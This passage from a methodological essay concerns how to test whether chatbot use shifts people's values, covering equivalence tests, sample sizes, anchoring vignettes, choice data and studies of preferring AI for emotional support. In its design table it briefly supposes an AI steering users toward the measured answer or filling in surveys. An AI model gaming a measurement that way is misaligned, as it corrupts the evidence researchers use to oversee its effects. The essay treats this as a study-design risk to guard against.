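If a chatbot instead makes people more alike, high scores fall and low scores rise. The spread shrinks, though the ranking may hardly change. Regression to the mean alone doesn't shrink the spread, because other people's answers drift outwards as the extreme ones move in.

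A change in values may not fully show in ratings if many people already give the top one. If 60 per cent of a group already give helping others the top rating, and everyone comes to care enough to answer half a point higher, the average rises by only 0.2 points, because that 60 per cent can't answer any higher. Items that describe more demanding commitments, such as giving up every weekend to help, would leave more room for ratings to rise.

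A battery can also miss a change that none of its questions cover. Someone may value kindness, security and success as much as before but no longer care whether she tells her troubles to a person or an AI.

### How small a difference a study can rule out

Suppose 50 people use a chatbot, 50 don't, and afterwards their average achievement ratings differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.34 to +0.44. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an effect four times as large as the one canvassers produced in ten minutes.

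An equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations combines two tests, one for whether the difference is above −0.1 and one for whether it is below +0.1, each with a 5 per cent threshold. A study passes both if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.28 to +0.38, so the study fails the equivalence test.

If the true difference is zero, the sample she needs for a 90 per cent chance of passing is

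people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × (1 − r²) / margin²

The first 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the second from the 90 per cent power. The correlation between the answers before and after is r, which is zero if nobody measured a baseline.

| Margin, in standard deviations | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 540 | about 275 |
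| 0.1 | about 2,165 | about 1,105 |
| 0.05 | about 8,660 | about 4,415 |

With 50 people per group and that baseline, a study can reliably support a margin no narrower than about 0.47. The thinking-partner experiment had groups of this size, and its largest effect on personal focus was 0.51.

Even the larger samples may be too small. The Dutch ratings of achievement correlated at only 0.47 with ratings a year later. With a baseline that weak, testing against a margin of 0.1 requires about 1,690 people per group. Without a baseline, the number required rises from 2,165 to about 3,500 per group if the true difference is 0.03 instead of zero. A claim that no value changed also requires every value to pass its test. With ten independent tests at 90 per cent power, the chance that all ten pass is about 35 per cent.

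### Looking for an anchor outside the battery

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fictional person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Anna, for example, works most weekends because she wants to run her department. Suppose people rate the importance of success to themselves at 4.0 both before and after a month with a chatbot, but their rating of its importance to Anna falls from 5.0 to 4.5. Anna's description hasn't changed, so people have probably become half a point stricter in how they use the scale. By their old standard, success now matters half a point more to them.

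This works only if people judge Anna and themselves by the same standard, and if their view of Anna stays the same. After discussing overwork with a chatbot, someone might come to see Anna as afraid of losing her job and not especially ambitious. Their rating of Anna would then fall even though their standard hadn't changed. Sébille and colleagues add that people's ratings of situations outside their own experience can change for irrelevant reasons, so vignettes about familiar lives are safer.

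The vignettes also need an equivalence test, not just a finding of no significant change. The margins of the two tests add up, so people's values could have changed by nearly 0.2 even if their own ratings and the standard each changed by less than 0.1.

Unseen items protect against a narrower error, in which people repeat answers they remember. Researchers can write more items than they need, estimate the loadings in a separate sample, and hold some items back until the last survey. If users and non-users agree on the familiar items but differ on the new ones, the users may have been repeating their earlier answers. But someone with a stricter standard of ambition will apply it to new items too, so these can't reveal the proportional shift.

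A friend or partner who doesn't use the AI can keep an old standard while the user acquires a new one. If the friend rates the user as more ambitious than before but the user's self-rating stays the same, the user's standard has probably changed. But friends mostly see conduct and have to guess at motives, and a friend who has heard a lot about chatbots may expect to see a change. A friend's standard can also shift, as the superiors' standards did in Craig's study of managers.

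Researchers can check whether people have changed without using a rating scale by looking at their choices. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) argues for this in happiness research, because nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly, but what people do later can test what they reported. Someone who turns down a dull promotion in March and accepts the same offer in September has changed in some way, whatever she answers on a questionnaire.

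### Whom people want to talk to

Choices have their own difficulties, as research on emotional support from AI shows. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, people chose again for their next such experience, this time between an AI companion and a human stranger. This comparison included 944 people from two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

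| | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with an AI (529 people) | 68% | 70.1% |
| Talked with a person (415 people) | 62% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows a clear effect of the randomly assigned partner. We can also use the first column, which follows from the group sizes they report, to see how choices changed. People who talked with an AI chose it about as often as before, while many of those who talked with a person became more willing to do so again. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and every group had a conversation, so we can't say how much the choices would have shifted without one. But these figures don't show that five minutes with an AI made people keener on AI than before.

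A 28-day study with OpenAI gives better evidence of that. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. On the first and last days, 981 people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick more than one answer, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

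| Topics | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The people with non-personal topics used the same chatbot for the same month and answered the same questions, but their choices hardly changed. So time and familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't explain the shift in the other groups. Ticking more boxes can't fully explain it either, because people chose humans less often. Only the group with personal topics showed a statistically significant fall in choosing a human compared with the non-personal group.

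But the groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6 per cent of one and 20.2 per cent of another chose AI. If they were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with a machine may have been more likely to drop out if they were assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the first choice, and regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap, not widened it. Still, the groups may have differed in other ways that affected how they changed.

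It is also unclear whether anybody's values changed. In the short experiments, after talking with an AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. If someone has always wanted a listener who understands her and now thinks a chatbot can be one, her beliefs about chatbots have changed, but what she wants from a listener may not have. To tell these changes apart, researchers could ask people to choose between a human and an AI listener described as equally understanding.

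Shi and colleagues point out that these were survey choices and that they did not observe whom people actually turned to. Observing behaviour would help, but it wouldn't show values directly either. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) separates behaviour from preferences and values, because clicks and views record what people do, not necessarily what they want on reflection. For example, a person may talk to a chatbot at midnight because her friends are asleep, not because she prefers it to them.

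### A design that combines the evidence

No single source is enough, but they have different weaknesses, so a study that combines them can rule out far more. The panel with staggered access, in which researchers give 3,000 people an AI subscription at three randomly assigned times, would be a good basis. Each part of the design below removes a different cause of a false result:

| Part of the design | What it removes |
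|---|---|
| Random order of access | False change from events in the news, from regression to the mean, and from people choosing for themselves when to start using AI |
| Surveys with no visible link to the subscription, and an AI with no access to the questions | False change from a wish to please the researchers or from an AI aiming at the measured answer |
| Surveys months apart, on days without AI use | False change from values that a conversation has only brought to mind |
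| Items held back until the last survey | False stability from repeated answers, and false change limited to familiar wording |
| Anchoring vignettes | False stability or false change from a new standard, including one that affects every item |
| Choices with real costs, and questions about what people expected from each option | False stability or false change from new scale use, and false change from new beliefs about the options |
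| Ratings by a friend who doesn't know when access began | False stability or false change from the way participants judge themselves |
| Comparisons of spread and retest correlations | False stability from opposite changes that cancel |
| Demanding items, and an open question about what matters to people | False stability from ceilings and from values that the battery leaves out |
| An equivalence margin fixed in advance | False stability from a sample too small to detect a change |
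| Supervised answers from a random part of each group | False results from an AI filling in the survey |

Some of the choices could come from the experiment itself, such as how much of a bonus people donate, and others from daily life. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that detects when someone consults a chatbot about, for example, a trip or a job application, and prompts them to rate the reply. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking, it prompts them to rate the reply again and requests permission to share the browsing in between. In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71. The trial collected ratings of replies, but the same tool could record choices, such as which job people applied for after discussing several.

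If nobody dropped out and baseline scores correlated at 0.7 with follow-up scores, comparing the first 1,000 people with the 2,000 still waiting would support an equivalence margin of about 0.09 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.47, the margin would be about 0.11. If only 39 per cent stayed to the end, as in the month-long study, the margin would be between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the correlation, so the researchers would have to recruit many more people or pay participants well to stay.

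If the two groups' achievement ratings agree within the margin, and so do the vignette ratings, the friends' ratings and the choices, stable values are by far the simplest explanation. A critic who still believed that values had changed would have to say that people became more ambitious, judged themselves more strictly without judging Anna more strictly, hid their added ambition from their friends, and turned down the same promotions as before.

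If people's ratings of their own ambition stay level while they rate Anna as less ambitious and apply for harder jobs, they have probably become more ambitious and also begun to judge ambition by a stricter standard. If they rate both themselves and Anna higher but make the same choices as before, this suggests that only their use of the scale has changed. The hardest case to interpret is when their choices change but both ratings stay the same. The researchers would then have to look at what people expected from the jobs, because a chatbot that had only told them about the salaries could produce the same result.
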